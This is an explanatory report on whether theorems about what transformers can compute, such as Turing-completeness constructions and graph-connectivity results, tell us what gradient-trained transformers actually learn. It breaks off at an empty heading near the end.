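# Does what transformers can compute tell us what trained transformers learn? Turing completeness, graph algorithms and gradient training

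## The question and the terms it needs

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction, usually of the next symbol. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing*. Since 2019, theorists have proved that transformers with suitable weights can simulate any Turing machine and carry out standard graph algorithms, under assumptions that differ from proof to proof. These results concern expressivity, which is the range of functions an architecture can compute for some choice of weights, regardless of how those weights are found. In practice, engineers find them by training. Learnability is whether a given training procedure, on given data, reaches weights that compute the target function. This report is about whether trained transformers carry out the algorithms that the architecture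 can express.

### Transformers and their training

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. A series of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network applies the same transformation to each vector separately.

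Attention works as follows. From the vector at each position i the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j is their dot product, and the softmax function converts the matches into positive weights that sum to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

The output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. If one match is far larger than the rest, the layer in effect copies from a single position. If all matches are equal, it averages over the whole input. *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) gives the full definition, in which each layer has several such "heads" side by side. The number of layers, or depth, stays the same however long the input is, so one pass through the network has only a fixed number of successive steps.

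Current chat models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In autoregressive generation, a decoder outputs a probability for every possible next token, a decoding rule picks one, the chosen token is appended to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that a model generates this way and takes as input before it gives its answer. Each intermediate token adds another pass through all the layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that transformers that can generate a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those that cannot.

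Training starts from random weights θ. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct outputs on a batch of examples, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The procedure takes a small step the other way,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. The only information about the task that enters this update is the loss on the examples. It has no term for the algorithm that produced the correct answers.

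### Turing machines and graphs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes an endless tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that scans one cell at a time and can move left or right, and a table of rules. The table gives an action and the next state for every combination of current state and scanned symbol. A two-row table is enough to print two alternating symbols forever. A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input.

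A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, it contains a single system that computes the function on inputs of every length. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) cites sixteen papers that claim this for transformers, but disputes what many of the proofs establish. Completeness is a property of the class, so a particular system in it may compute very little. Python is Turing-complete, for example, but a Python program may only print "hello".

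A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) also put 1s on the diagonal, so that a walk through the graph can stay at a node for a step. The entry for nodes i and j in Aᵏ is then the number of k-step walks from i to j.

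Two nodes are connected if a path joins them, and graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether two given nodes are connected. In a graph with n nodes, the entry for i and j in Aⁿ is positive exactly when i and j are connected, and matrix powering uses this fact to find connected pairs. The distance between two connected nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest such distance. Six nodes in a row have diameter 5, so the entry for the two end nodes is 0 in A⁴ and 1 in A⁵.

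Programmers more often solve connectivity by search. Breadth-first search starts at one node, visits all its neighbours, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on, in order of distance from the start. Depth-first search follows a single route until it can go no further, backs up to the last node with an unvisited neighbour, and continues from there. Both visit exactly the nodes connected to the start, so they give the same answer to every question about connectivity, though they take different steps to reach it.

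### The inference, written out

The passage from a theorem to a trained model is an argument with three premises.

- P1. Some setting of a transformer's weights implements algorithm A.
- P2. The trained model has that architecture.
- P3. If suitable weights exist and the training data are consistent with A, training finds weights that implement A.
- Conclusion. The trained model has learned A.

If the data are consistent with A, meaning that every label is the one A would give, the conclusion follows, but only with P3. Just before training begins, the same network has random weights. P1 is still true of its architecture and P2's description still fits it, but its answers are noise. According to P1, good weights exist somewhere among all possible weights, and according to P2, the model's weights are somewhere in that same space. Neither premise implies that the model's weights are near the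 good ones, so the argument depends entirely on P3 to establish this.

P3 is a demanding premise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) starts from the standard division of deep learning theory into approximation (which functions a network can represent efficiently), optimization (when training reaches useful solutions) and generalization (why a model performs well beyond its training sample). P1 is a statement about approximation. P3 requires gradient training to reduce the loss and to find, among all the weight settings with low loss on the examples, one that also computes A on other inputs. Bhattamishra gives three reasons why learning can be hard: the examples may be too few to single out a good solution, the search for it may be computationally intractable, or the architecture may contain no good solution. A proof of P1 rules out only the third.

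Specialists rarely assert P3 explicitly. In their 2024 survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues call expressivity "a prerequisite for trainability", which means it is necessary but may not be sufficient. Bhattamishra writes that expressivity does not directly imply learnability. People tend to assume P3 implicitly when they cite a theorem about an architecture as evidence that a particular trained model has an ability.

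P3 is very probably false as a law without exceptions, and some of the evidence comes from very simple tasks. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to report whether a given edge exists in a graph, which requires no search. The models failed when the training signal covered only the final answer, but the task became learnable when it covered every edge. This suggests that the network could represent a solution from the outset, but that training on the final answer alone did not lead to it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a similar explanation for experiments with longer inputs, arguing that the networks have enough depth, width and precision to express the true solution, so their shortfalls must come from the dynamics of learning. It remains an open question which architectures, tasks and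 data P3 holds for.

Conversely, if no setting of the weights computes a function, no optimizer or amount of data can produce a model that computes it, because training always ends with some setting of the weights. But this only rules out computing the function on all inputs. A network may still answer most inputs correctly, or all inputs up to a certain length. A model's failure on a task that a theory rules out also does not confirm the theory's explanation. Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could not fit even the training examples for parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They attributed the failure to optimization, although several of the theories they tested had predicted it based on limits to expressivity.

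### Four claims and a toy case

"The model has learned the algorithm" can mean four things. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another, so each needs its own name.

- Representability: some weights of this architecture implement A.
- Training-distribution accuracy: the model answers correctly on inputs drawn in the same way as its training data.
- Full correctness up to size n: the model answers correctly on every valid input up to that size, including unusual ones.
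- Same steps: the model's internal computation goes through the steps of A.

A small example shows how large the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. The inputs are graphs with six, seven or eight nodes, two of them marked, and the task is to say whether the marked nodes are connected. Let A be breadth-first search. Suppose that in every training graph, five nodes form a cluster in which each has at least two neighbours, and the other nodes have no neighbours. The cluster must be connected, because two separate parts would need at least three nodes each. The marked nodes in these graphs are therefore connected exactly when both belong to the cluster.

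Now imagine three models with the same architecture, large enough to hold any of the three procedures below, and with different weights.

One is a lookup table with an entry for every graph of six to eight labelled nodes and every pair of marked nodes. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible graphs on six nodes and about 268 million on eight, so the full table has roughly 7.6 billion entries. It would be wildly impractical to build, but it is finite, and Altabaa and colleagues note that a large enough model may solve a task of fixed size by memorizing such a table. The table gives the right answer for every graph of six to eight nodes but has no entry for a graph with nine.

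The next model applies a degree rule, outputting "connected" when both marked nodes have at least two neighbours (a node's degree is its number of neighbours). The rule is always right on the training graphs. In a graph made of two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, so the rule outputs "connected" for all fifteen pairs and is wrong about the nine whose nodes are in different triangles. In a row of six nodes, every pair is connected, but the rule outputs "not connected" for the nine pairs that include an end node, which has only one neighbour. Ye and colleagues found a rule of this kind in transformers they had trained.

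The remaining model runs breadth-first search. Given the two triangles, it starts at one node, reaches the other two nodes of that triangle, finds nothing new and outputs "not connected". Given the six nodes in a row, it starts at one end, reaches one new node per round and gets to the other end in the fifth round.

| Model | Right on the training distribution | Right on every graph of six to eight nodes | Takes the steps of breadth-first search |
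|---|---|---|---|
| Full lookup table | yes | yes | no |
| Degree rule | yes | no | no |
| Breadth-first search | yes | yes | yes |

Representability has no column because the entry would be "yes" in every row. The three models share an architecture, so what it can represent doesn't distinguish between them. A perfect score on fresh graphs from the training distribution doesn't either. The degree rule fails on the triangles, but the lookup table still answers correctly. To tell the lookup table from the search, an experimenter has to test graphs with nine nodes or look inside the model. Even a model that answered correctly at every size might be using depth-first search or matrix powering, so correct answers alone never establish the claim about steps.

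The case also shows that P3's condition that the data be "consistent with A" doesn't single out A. These data are as consistent with the degree rule and the table as with breadth-first search, and a loss that counts wrong answers is zero for all three. The labels therefore can't determine which of them training reaches. That must depend on the architecture, the starting weights, or a tendency of the optimizer to reach some solutions before others. Different training graphs could rule out some of these solutions, though. Including a handful of separate triangles, for example, would raise the degree rule's loss.

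### Expressivity as evidence

The theorems may still be relevant to trained models. The best argument that they are treats expressivity as evidence, rather than proof, about what transformers will learn in training.

A short calculation supports it. Let R be the statement that an architecture can represent a function, and L the statement that training produces a model that computes it. By the converse above, L implies R, and therefore

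P(L | R) = P(L) / P(R).

Since P(R) is at most 1, finding out that R holds can never make L less likely, and it makes L more likely whenever R was in doubt and L had a nonzero probability. P1 is therefore evidence for the conclusion, and its strength depends on how much doubt about R it removes. If a theory implies that nearly everything is representable, P(R) is close to 1, and dividing by it barely changes the estimate. Turing-completeness is the extreme case because it covers every computable function, so it cannot distinguish the functions that training will produce from those it won't.

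Altabaa and colleagues used seven theories to predict which of 19 tasks transformers would learn, then trained small transformers on each task. They counted a task as learned if at least one training run scored above 90 per cent at the largest input size tested, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The transformers learned eight of the 19 tasks. One of the theories uses TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with threshold gates can solve. Under standard assumptions about precision, fixed-depth transformers that don't generate intermediate tokens can't solve problems outside TC0. Seventeen of the tasks are in TC0, and the transformers learned eight of those, a success rate of 47 per cent compared with 42 per cent for all 19. Predicting success on the tasks in TC0 and failure on the other two was correct for ten tasks, while predicting failure on every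 task would have been correct for eleven.

C-RASP did much better. It is a small programming language whose basic operation counts how many earlier positions satisfy a condition, and every C-RASP program translates into a transformer. A program that decides whether a string has more 1s than 0s, for example, needs two counts and a comparison. Seven of the 19 tasks have a C-RASP program, and the transformers learned six of them. C-RASP matched 16 of the 19 outcomes, and 13 of 16 on inputs longer than those in training. Both were the best scores of the seven theories.

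The formula cannot explain this success, since C-RASP does not cover everything that transformers can compute. The networks also learned two tasks outside C-RASP, both of which involve fetching an item from elsewhere in the input. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) offers a reason. Transformers can represent problems outside a variant of C-RASP, but they need larger models or larger weights as the input grows. If training tends towards simpler solutions, it should avoid those that have to grow with the input. On this reading, whether the architecture has one compact version of an algorithm that works for all input lengths matters much more than whether it can represent the algorithm at all.

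Other studies also support a link between what an architecture can express and what it learns. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025), a theorem about depth predicted how many layers transformers needed to handle longer inputs on one family of tasks. Bhattamishra compared transformers with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, and found that each architecture generally performs better after training on the tasks it represents more easily. At a much larger scale, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model with recurrent layers. They prove that this mixture is more expressive. The new model matched the old one's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. However, it is no longer a pure transformer,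 and they concede that greater expressivity on formal problems does not immediately imply a better language model.

Even this form of the affirmative view has weak points. Altabaa and colleagues used only nineteen tasks and chose many of them because the theories disagreed about them, so the percentages don't indicate the success rate on tasks in general. Across all seven theories, predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that theorists usually predict success by constructing the weights by hand, which doesn't guarantee that training can find them.

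## How a transformer can simulate a Turing machine

The best-known support for P1, the premise that some setting of a transformer's weights implements a given algorithm, is a proof by Pérez, Marinković and Barceló. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that reproduces the machine's run step by step. The journal version is *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021).

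A transformer can simulate a Turing machine without a tape because attention can recover the position of the machine's head and the symbol in a cell from the input and the vectors generated so far. The position is the sum of the head's past moves, and the symbol is whatever the machine last wrote in that cell.

### The construction

Pérez and colleagues use the original form of the transformer, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input into a list of vectors. The decoder then generates output vectors one at a time, attending to the encoder's vectors and its own earlier outputs.

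The output vector yₜ describes the simulated machine after t steps. It holds the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and the direction of the last move. States and symbols are written as one-hot codes, which are lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The starting vector y₀ describes the machine before its first step. The proof shows by induction how three decoder layers produce yₜ from y₀, …, yₜ₋₁.

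**Decoder layer 1 applies the transition table.** The previous vector contains a state and a symbol, and the table lists the machine's action for each such pair. For each possible pair, the feed-forward network adds the matching entries of the two one-hot codes and subtracts 1. The result is 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 or less for every other pair, so clipping negative values to 0 leaves a one-hot code for the pair. Multiplying this code by a matrix gives the new state, the symbol to write and the move. The same layer attends to the encoder and copies input symbol number t, which the decoder uses while the machine is still reading its input.

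**Decoder layer 2 finds the head's position.** Its queries and keys are all zero, so attention weights all the moves so far equally and returns their average, counting right as +1 and left as −1. This average is cₜ/t, where cₜ is the number of the cell under the head at time t.

**Decoder layer 3 finds the last symbol written to that cell.** It attends to the earlier time j for which the following quantity is closest to zero:

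χⱼ = (1 / (t(j+1))) · (cₜ − cⱼ + 1 / (3t(j+1)))

This is the dot product of a query (cₜ/t, 1/t, 1/(3t²)) and a key (1/(j+1), −cⱼ/(j+1), 1/(j+1)²), so the layer can compare two cells without dividing out the averages. If the head was on a different cell at time j, the absolute value of χⱼ is at least 2/(3t²). If it was on the same cell, the absolute value is at most 1/(3t²), so any visit to that cell gives a value closer to zero than a visit to any other cell. Among several visits to the same cell, the latest comes closest to zero because the small extra term inside the brackets shrinks as j grows.

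A last feed-forward step selects the symbol for yₜ. While the machine is still reading the input, this is the copied input symbol. After that, it is the symbol that layer 3 retrieved, or the blank if the head has reached a new cell. Layer 3 returns time t−1 to mark a new cell. This cannot be the time of an earlier visit to the same cell, because the construction covers only machines whose heads move at every step. These machines also never go left of their starting cell, and they begin by scanning the whole input from left to right. Pérez and colleagues note that every Turing machine has an equivalent that meets these conditions.

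The transformer has one encoder layer, three decoder layers and vectors of width 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of tape symbols. Its size depends on the machine being simulated, but not on the length of the input or the run.

### Adding one to a binary number

A machine that adds 1 to a binary number, for example, has four states (start, read, carry and done) and three symbols (0, 1 and the blank), so the formula gives vectors of 8 + 12 + 11 = 31 numbers. The machine starts on cell 0, the blank cell to the left of the input. It enters the read state and moves right, leaving every bit unchanged, until it reaches the blank after the last bit. It then enters the carry state and moves left, changing each 1 to 0. When it reaches a 0 or a blank, it writes 1, moves right and enters the done state.

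On the input 01, which is the number 1, the run takes six steps and leaves 10, the number 2.

| Time t | State | Layer 2 returns | Cell | Layer 3 returns | Symbol under the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | 1/1 | 1 | nothing needed | 0, from the input |
| 2 | read | 2/2 | 2 | nothing needed | 1, from the input |
| 3 | read | 3/3 | 3 | time 2, meaning a new cell | blank |
| 4 | carry | 2/4 | 2 | time 2, which wrote 1 | 1 |
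| 5 | carry | 1/5 | 1 | time 1, which wrote 0 | 0 |
| 6 | done | 2/6 | 2 | time 4, which wrote 0 | 0 |

To produce the row for time 4, layer 1 looks up "read, blank" in the table and gets "carry, write a blank, move left". Layer 2 averages the moves +1, +1, +1 and −1 and returns 2/4, so the head is on cell 2. The head was last there at time 2, when the machine read a 1 and wrote it back. Layer 3 retrieves that 1.

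For time 5, the table entry for "carry, 1" is "carry, write 0, move left". The moves now add up to 1, so layer 3 finds the 0 that the machine wrote on cell 1 at time 1.

At time 6, the machine follows the entry for "carry, 0", which is "done, write 1, move right", and the head returns to cell 2. The machine has written to this cell twice, first a 1 at time 2 and then a 0 at time 4, which replaced the 1. The absolute value of χⱼ is 1/972 for time 2 and 1/2,700 for time 4. Layer 3 returns the 0 because the value for time 4 is smaller.

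### A version for decoders

Unlike the construction by Pérez and colleagues, chat models have no separate encoder and feed back tokens instead of vectors. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) give a version that fits chat models better. The input is a prompt, and each token the decoder then generates gives the new state, the symbol just written and the move. The last three steps of the increment would become the tokens "carry, blank, left", "carry, 0, left" and "done, 1, right". To generate the next token, the decoder sums the moves to locate the current cell, finds the last symbol written there, and applies the transition table.

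Its lookup also uses a simpler score. Apart from a term that is the same for every candidate, the score of position j is −(h − hᵢ)² + j/(2(i+1)), where i is the current position, hᵢ is the current cell and h is the cell the machine wrote to in the step recorded at j. A wrong cell lowers the score by at least 1 and the tie-breaking second term adds at most 1/2, so the most recent write to the current cell has the highest score.

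These intermediate tokens are a chain of thought. Chiang and colleagues point out that the simulation fails if the decoder has to answer without generating them first. In their example, the decoder simulates a machine that checks whether the number of 1s in a string is a power of two. For the input 11, it generates six intermediate tokens before it accepts.

### What the proof assumes

Pérez and colleagues replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among positions tied for the highest score. At time 6 of the increment, softmax applied to the same six scores would give time 4 and the outdated time 2 about 18 per cent of the weight each, and every other position at least 12 per cent, so attention would retrieve a blend of everything the machine had written instead of a single symbol.

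Multiplying the scores by a large constant brings softmax closer to hard attention. Here a factor of about 7,000 would make the weight on time 4 ninety-nine times the weight on time 2. But the gap between the scores shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. If a machine returns at time 1,001 to a cell it visited at times 997 and 999, the scores for those two visits differ by roughly 10⁻¹⁵, so the factor has to exceed 10¹⁵.

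The proof also needs positional encodings containing the position i, 1/i and 1/i², and unbounded precision to store them. Layer 2 alone requires unbounded precision because the average moves for neighbouring cells differ by only 1/t, so longer runs need more digits to tell the cells apart.

Pérez and colleagues prove that their transformers are no longer Turing-complete if precision is fixed. Without positional encodings, the model's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input. It cannot distinguish aabb from aaabbb, so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. Adding positional encodings does not remove this limit, because fixed precision allows only finitely many of them, which amounts to using a larger alphabet. Precision must therefore grow with the length of the run, which is one reason for the objection that such theorems concern families of models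 rather than any single model.

Pérez and colleagues are strict about the input encoding and the test for when to stop, requiring that a Turing machine can compute both in linear time. Otherwise, the encoding or the test could perform the computation that the proof attributes to the transformer.

### Simulating a recurrent network

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, reached the same conclusion without simulating a Turing machine directly. They start from a theorem that Siegelmann and Sontag published in 1992: recurrent networks are Turing-complete if their numbers have unlimited precision. With each new element x, such a network updates a hidden state h:

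hₜ = g(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b),

where g is a feed-forward network. If a transformer can carry out this update, it inherits the result.

One attention head, one encoder layer and one decoder layer are enough to simulate a Turing machine. Each output vector contains the current hidden state. Attention uses the positional encoding to fetch the next input symbol from the encoder, and the decoder's feed-forward network computes the update. The hidden state contains the whole tape, so the model never retrieves the head position or tape contents from earlier steps.

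Siegelmann and Sontag fit a tape into a hidden state by treating the tape as two stacks, one on each side of the head, and storing each stack as a single base-4 fraction. A 1 becomes the digit 3 and a 0 becomes the digit 1, so the stack 10, with 1 on top, is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the top symbol of a stack stored as x, the network computes 4x − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives 1 for the stack 10 and 0 for the stack 01, which is stored as 0.4375.

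Every new symbol on a stack adds a base-4 digit, or two bits, so the precision must grow in proportion to the amount of tape the machine uses. In the construction of Pérez and colleagues, it grows only with the logarithm of the running time. A machine that fills a million cells would need numbers of about two million bits with the stack encoding.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove completeness without positional encodings, provided that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions in both the encoder and the decoder. This doesn't contradict Pérez and colleagues, whose encoder sees the whole input at once. This masking lets the network track what fraction of the symbols so far are a's, b's and so on. When it moves forward one position, only the fraction for the symbol at the new position can rise, which identifies that symbol.

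### How power grows with the number of tokens

A transformer must generate about t tokens to simulate a machine that runs for t steps, so limiting the tokens limits the computation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) worked out how this limit affects what can be computed, adapting the 2019 construction to decoders. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note that the adaptation required some changes to the standard architecture, such as a modified normalization step and a rule that positions cannot attend to themselves.

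With a logarithmic number of tokens, about 20 for an input of a million symbols, the decoder gains very little. An ordinary computer can reproduce its answer by storing those few tokens and recomputing everything else as needed, so the decoder solves only problems that can be solved with a logarithmic amount of memory.

If a transformer can write a number of intermediate tokens linear in the input length, it can recognise every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one pass over the input, so one token per symbol is enough to record the changing state. A fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately probably can't recognise some regular languages. One example is tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps, which is outside TC0 if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true.

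Decoders that generate a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They can solve all of these problems because simulating a machine that takes, say, n³ steps requires about n³ tokens, and they can't solve any others because a computer can run the transformer itself in polynomial time.

These results still assume hard attention and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the run.

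### Softmax and low precision

Practical transformers use softmax and round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein set out to prove Turing machine simulation under those conditions by letting the model's depth and width grow slowly with the length of the run.

Their main idea is to allow only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside the network. Positions are written in binary, with −1 in place of 0 and the lowest bit first, so position 11 becomes (1, 1, −1, 1). The dot product of this vector with itself is 4, while its dot product with the vector for position 10, which differs in one bit, is 2. However long the run, a wrong position scores at least 2 lower than the right one, so the scores no longer crowd together. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the total difference between softmax and hard attention weights over n positions is at most 2ne^(−β), where β is the gap between the best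 score and the next lower score. Moderately scaling up the queries and keys increases β and makes this error small.

Rounding also adds errors. To correct them, the construction adds an extra feed-forward network after each attention layer, which doubles the depth. This network moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to exactly that number.

With so few values available, the network can't store an average such as 2/6, so it needs other ways to do the two lookups. At regular intervals, the model writes out the head's position in binary as part of its chain of thought. To find the current position, it starts from the last one written and adds the moves made since, layer by layer. To find the latest write to a cell, it runs a binary search over past positions, with one layer for each bit. A run of a million tokens needs 20-bit positions and a run of a trillion needs 40-bit ones, so squaring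 the run's length roughly doubles the depth.

The table follows Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison with earlier proofs and omits constant factors. T is the longest running time the model has to handle, S is the largest amount of tape, and t is the number of steps in a particular run.

| Proof | Depth | Width | Precision in bits | Generated tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | constant | constant | log T | t | hard |
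| Bhattamishra and colleagues | constant | constant | S | t | hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | log T | t | hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log T | log T | log log T | t | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log S | log S | log log S | t | softmax |

The last row is for a model that regularly writes a summary of the machine's state, tape and head positions, then discards all earlier text. Its context therefore grows with the length of the tape rather than with the running time.

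Each proof in the table lets some resource grow, and other proofs let different resources grow. Li and colleagues (2024) keep depth and precision constant, but their positional encodings contain the circuit that the model simulates, so the number of parameters grows with the running time. Li and Wang (2026) keep depth, width and precision constant, but their positional encodings depend on a known limit on the tape, and the number of tokens per machine step rises with that limit. A softmax proof by Jiang and colleagues (2026) needs exponentially many tokens.

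Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The same kind of rounding can break the earlier logarithmic-precision constructions on short inputs, even with 32 bits. If their calculation is right, low precision alone does not prevent models of realistic size from representing these algorithms, although the result covers only runs up to a length chosen in advance.

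### Where the weights come from

In all of these proofs, the theorist sets the weights by hand. For example, in decoder layer 1 of the increment machine's transformer, the matrix that holds the transition table has a row for "carry, 1". That row has a 1 in the column for "carry, write 0, move left", as the machine's table specifies, and zeros everywhere else. To change the rule, the theorist would move the 1 to another column. Brösamle and Eckstein automated the process for their construction with Python code that compiles a Turing machine into a transformer. They tested the resulting models on random machines, and the models worked without any training.

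None of the proofs involves data, a loss function or an optimizer, so they support P1 but not P3. Pérez and colleagues write that Turing completeness "does not ensure the ability to actually learn algorithms in practice". They also discuss earlier reports that the original transformer performed poorly on inputs longer than those in its training data, and see no conflict with their theorem.

In a separate experiment, Brösamle and Eckstein trained models to test whether theorems with more realistic assumptions are a better guide to what transformers learn. The models learned to imitate a depth-first search for solving Sudokus from examples that spelled out every step. Six-layer models did well when they wrote regular summaries, but without summaries, those trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens began to fail well before that length.

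Constructions with logarithmic precision suggest fixing the problem by storing numbers with more bits, while Brösamle and Eckstein's construction suggests using a larger model. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but going from six layers to eight fixed the problem.

This is modest evidence for their approach, because it comes from one task and extra layers might help for reasons unrelated to the construction. Their theorem shows that logarithmic depth is enough, but they leave open whether it is necessary, so the theorem did not imply that six layers would fail. Longer training also reduced the failures somewhat, which suggests that the six-layer model was limited at least partly by its training.

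The experiment shows that training can produce a model that follows a long algorithm reliably. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles whose full search took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each. But the training data contained every step of the search, and each summary took up about the same space, however long the search had run. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that even their more realistic theorems overestimate what transformers learn. For example, they prove that a transformer can recognise any regular language up to a chosen input length, yet transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

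## Whether the theorems describe one fixed, trained model

P2, the premise that the trained model has the architecture in the theorem, looks like the safest step in the argument, but it is open to doubt. *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) relies on it to move from the mathematics of the transformer to the conclusion that a transformer is "a fully capable, programmable computer". A model in use has a fixed context window (the largest number of tokens it can read in one pass) and stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits. But nearly all the proofs need a longer window or more bits as the run gets longer, so it isn't obvious that they describe any single model.

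### The order of the quantifiers

Two claims are easy to confuse here because they differ mainly in word order.

- Family claim (∀M ∀n ∃T): for every Turing machine M and every length n, there is a transformer T that simulates M on all inputs of up to n symbols.
- Single-model claim (∀M ∃T ∀n): for every Turing machine M, there is one transformer T that simulates M on inputs of every length n.

Turing-completeness requires the single-model claim. That claim implies the family claim, but not the other way round.

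The claim that a suitable transformer exists for each input length n is almost trivial unless it limits how fast the transformers grow with n. For any one n, a lookup table of the correct outputs is enough, even for functions that no Turing machine computes. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, but a finite list of correct answers exists for programs of up to 100 symbols, even if nobody can write it down. The published results are stronger than this only because they also bound the size, precision or context window that each length requires.

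The proof by Pérez and colleagues uses the same weights at every length, so it satisfies the single-model claim if numbers can have unlimited digits. On real hardware, each longer run would need a version with more bits and a longer window. Brösamle and Eckstein call a construction "uniform" if its depth, width and parameters stay fixed. They point out that most uniform constructions lose this property when softmax replaces hard attention, because the factor that sharpens attention has to grow with the context. The only uniform softmax proof they know of is in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2026), and its precision grows in proportion to the running time.

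### One transformer under different context rules

Akhlaghpour raised the problem in a 2024 blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, calling the published claims of Turing-completeness "all misleading". The post prompted Cui and colleagues to write their position paper, which turns the criticism into definitions. Of the sixteen papers they examine, fourteen let the window grow, and twelve of those also need precision that grows or has no limit. They compare such results with Savage's 1972 theorem about circuits. If a program solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each n there is a circuit of size about T(n)² that solves it for inputs of length n. No single circuit is universal, however, because each accepts inputs of only one length.

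*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs one transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The paper acknowledges that its construction needs an unbounded context window, a limitation it says it shares with other work on the subject.

Cui and colleagues propose studying a fixed system instead. It consists of a transformer with a fixed window of N tokens and fixed precision, a rule for picking the next token, and a context manager, which is a fixed procedure for choosing the N tokens that the transformer reads at each step. The manager has to be simple, because if it could run Python, the system would be Turing-complete whatever the transformer did. Cui and colleagues therefore allow it only a small fixed amount of working memory and basic operations on a queue of tokens, such as removing the first token or adding one at the end.

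If the manager summarizes, the transformer replaces the contents of a full window with a short summary and reads on. All the information the system keeps must then fit in the window, so it has a fixed amount of memory and can recognise only regular languages. It can't, for example, check whether the two halves of a string are identical for strings of every length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens, the window can hold about 16.6 million bits. There are more strings of 17 million bits than possible window contents, so at least two of these strings must leave the same contents behind, and the system can't then distinguish them. The summaries in Brösamle and Eckstein's Turing machine proof avoid this limit only because the window grows with the tape.

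A manager that appends keeps the whole sequence in a queue. At each step, it gives the transformer the N tokens at the front, adds the new token at the back and removes the one at the front. The window passes over the sequence repeatedly, and the transformer can rewrite the sequence on each pass. Such systems can do exactly what a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input length, even with a window of two tokens. For example, they can compare the two halves of a string by marking off one matching pair on each pass. By contrast, a chat model that keeps only its most recent N tokens loses the older text, so its memory is again constant.

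| Context rule | Where the memory is | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize when the window is full | in the window | at most constant space |
| Append one token, remove one | in a queue as long as the input | exactly linear space |
| Append up to two tokens, remove one | in a queue that can grow | Turing-complete |
| Read from and write to external memory | in an unlimited store | Turing-complete |

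The last two rows come from papers by Schuurmans and co-workers in 2023 and 2024. Cui and colleagues note gaps in both. The growing-queue result still lacks a proof that a transformer can produce the required pairs of tokens. For external memory, Schuurmans tested an existing language model and found that it could carry out every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language, but gave no construction showing how a transformer does this. That test is unusual among the sixteen papers because it used a model with trained weights. A universal machine has a finite table of rules, so an experimenter can check every entry.

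### A transformer of constant size

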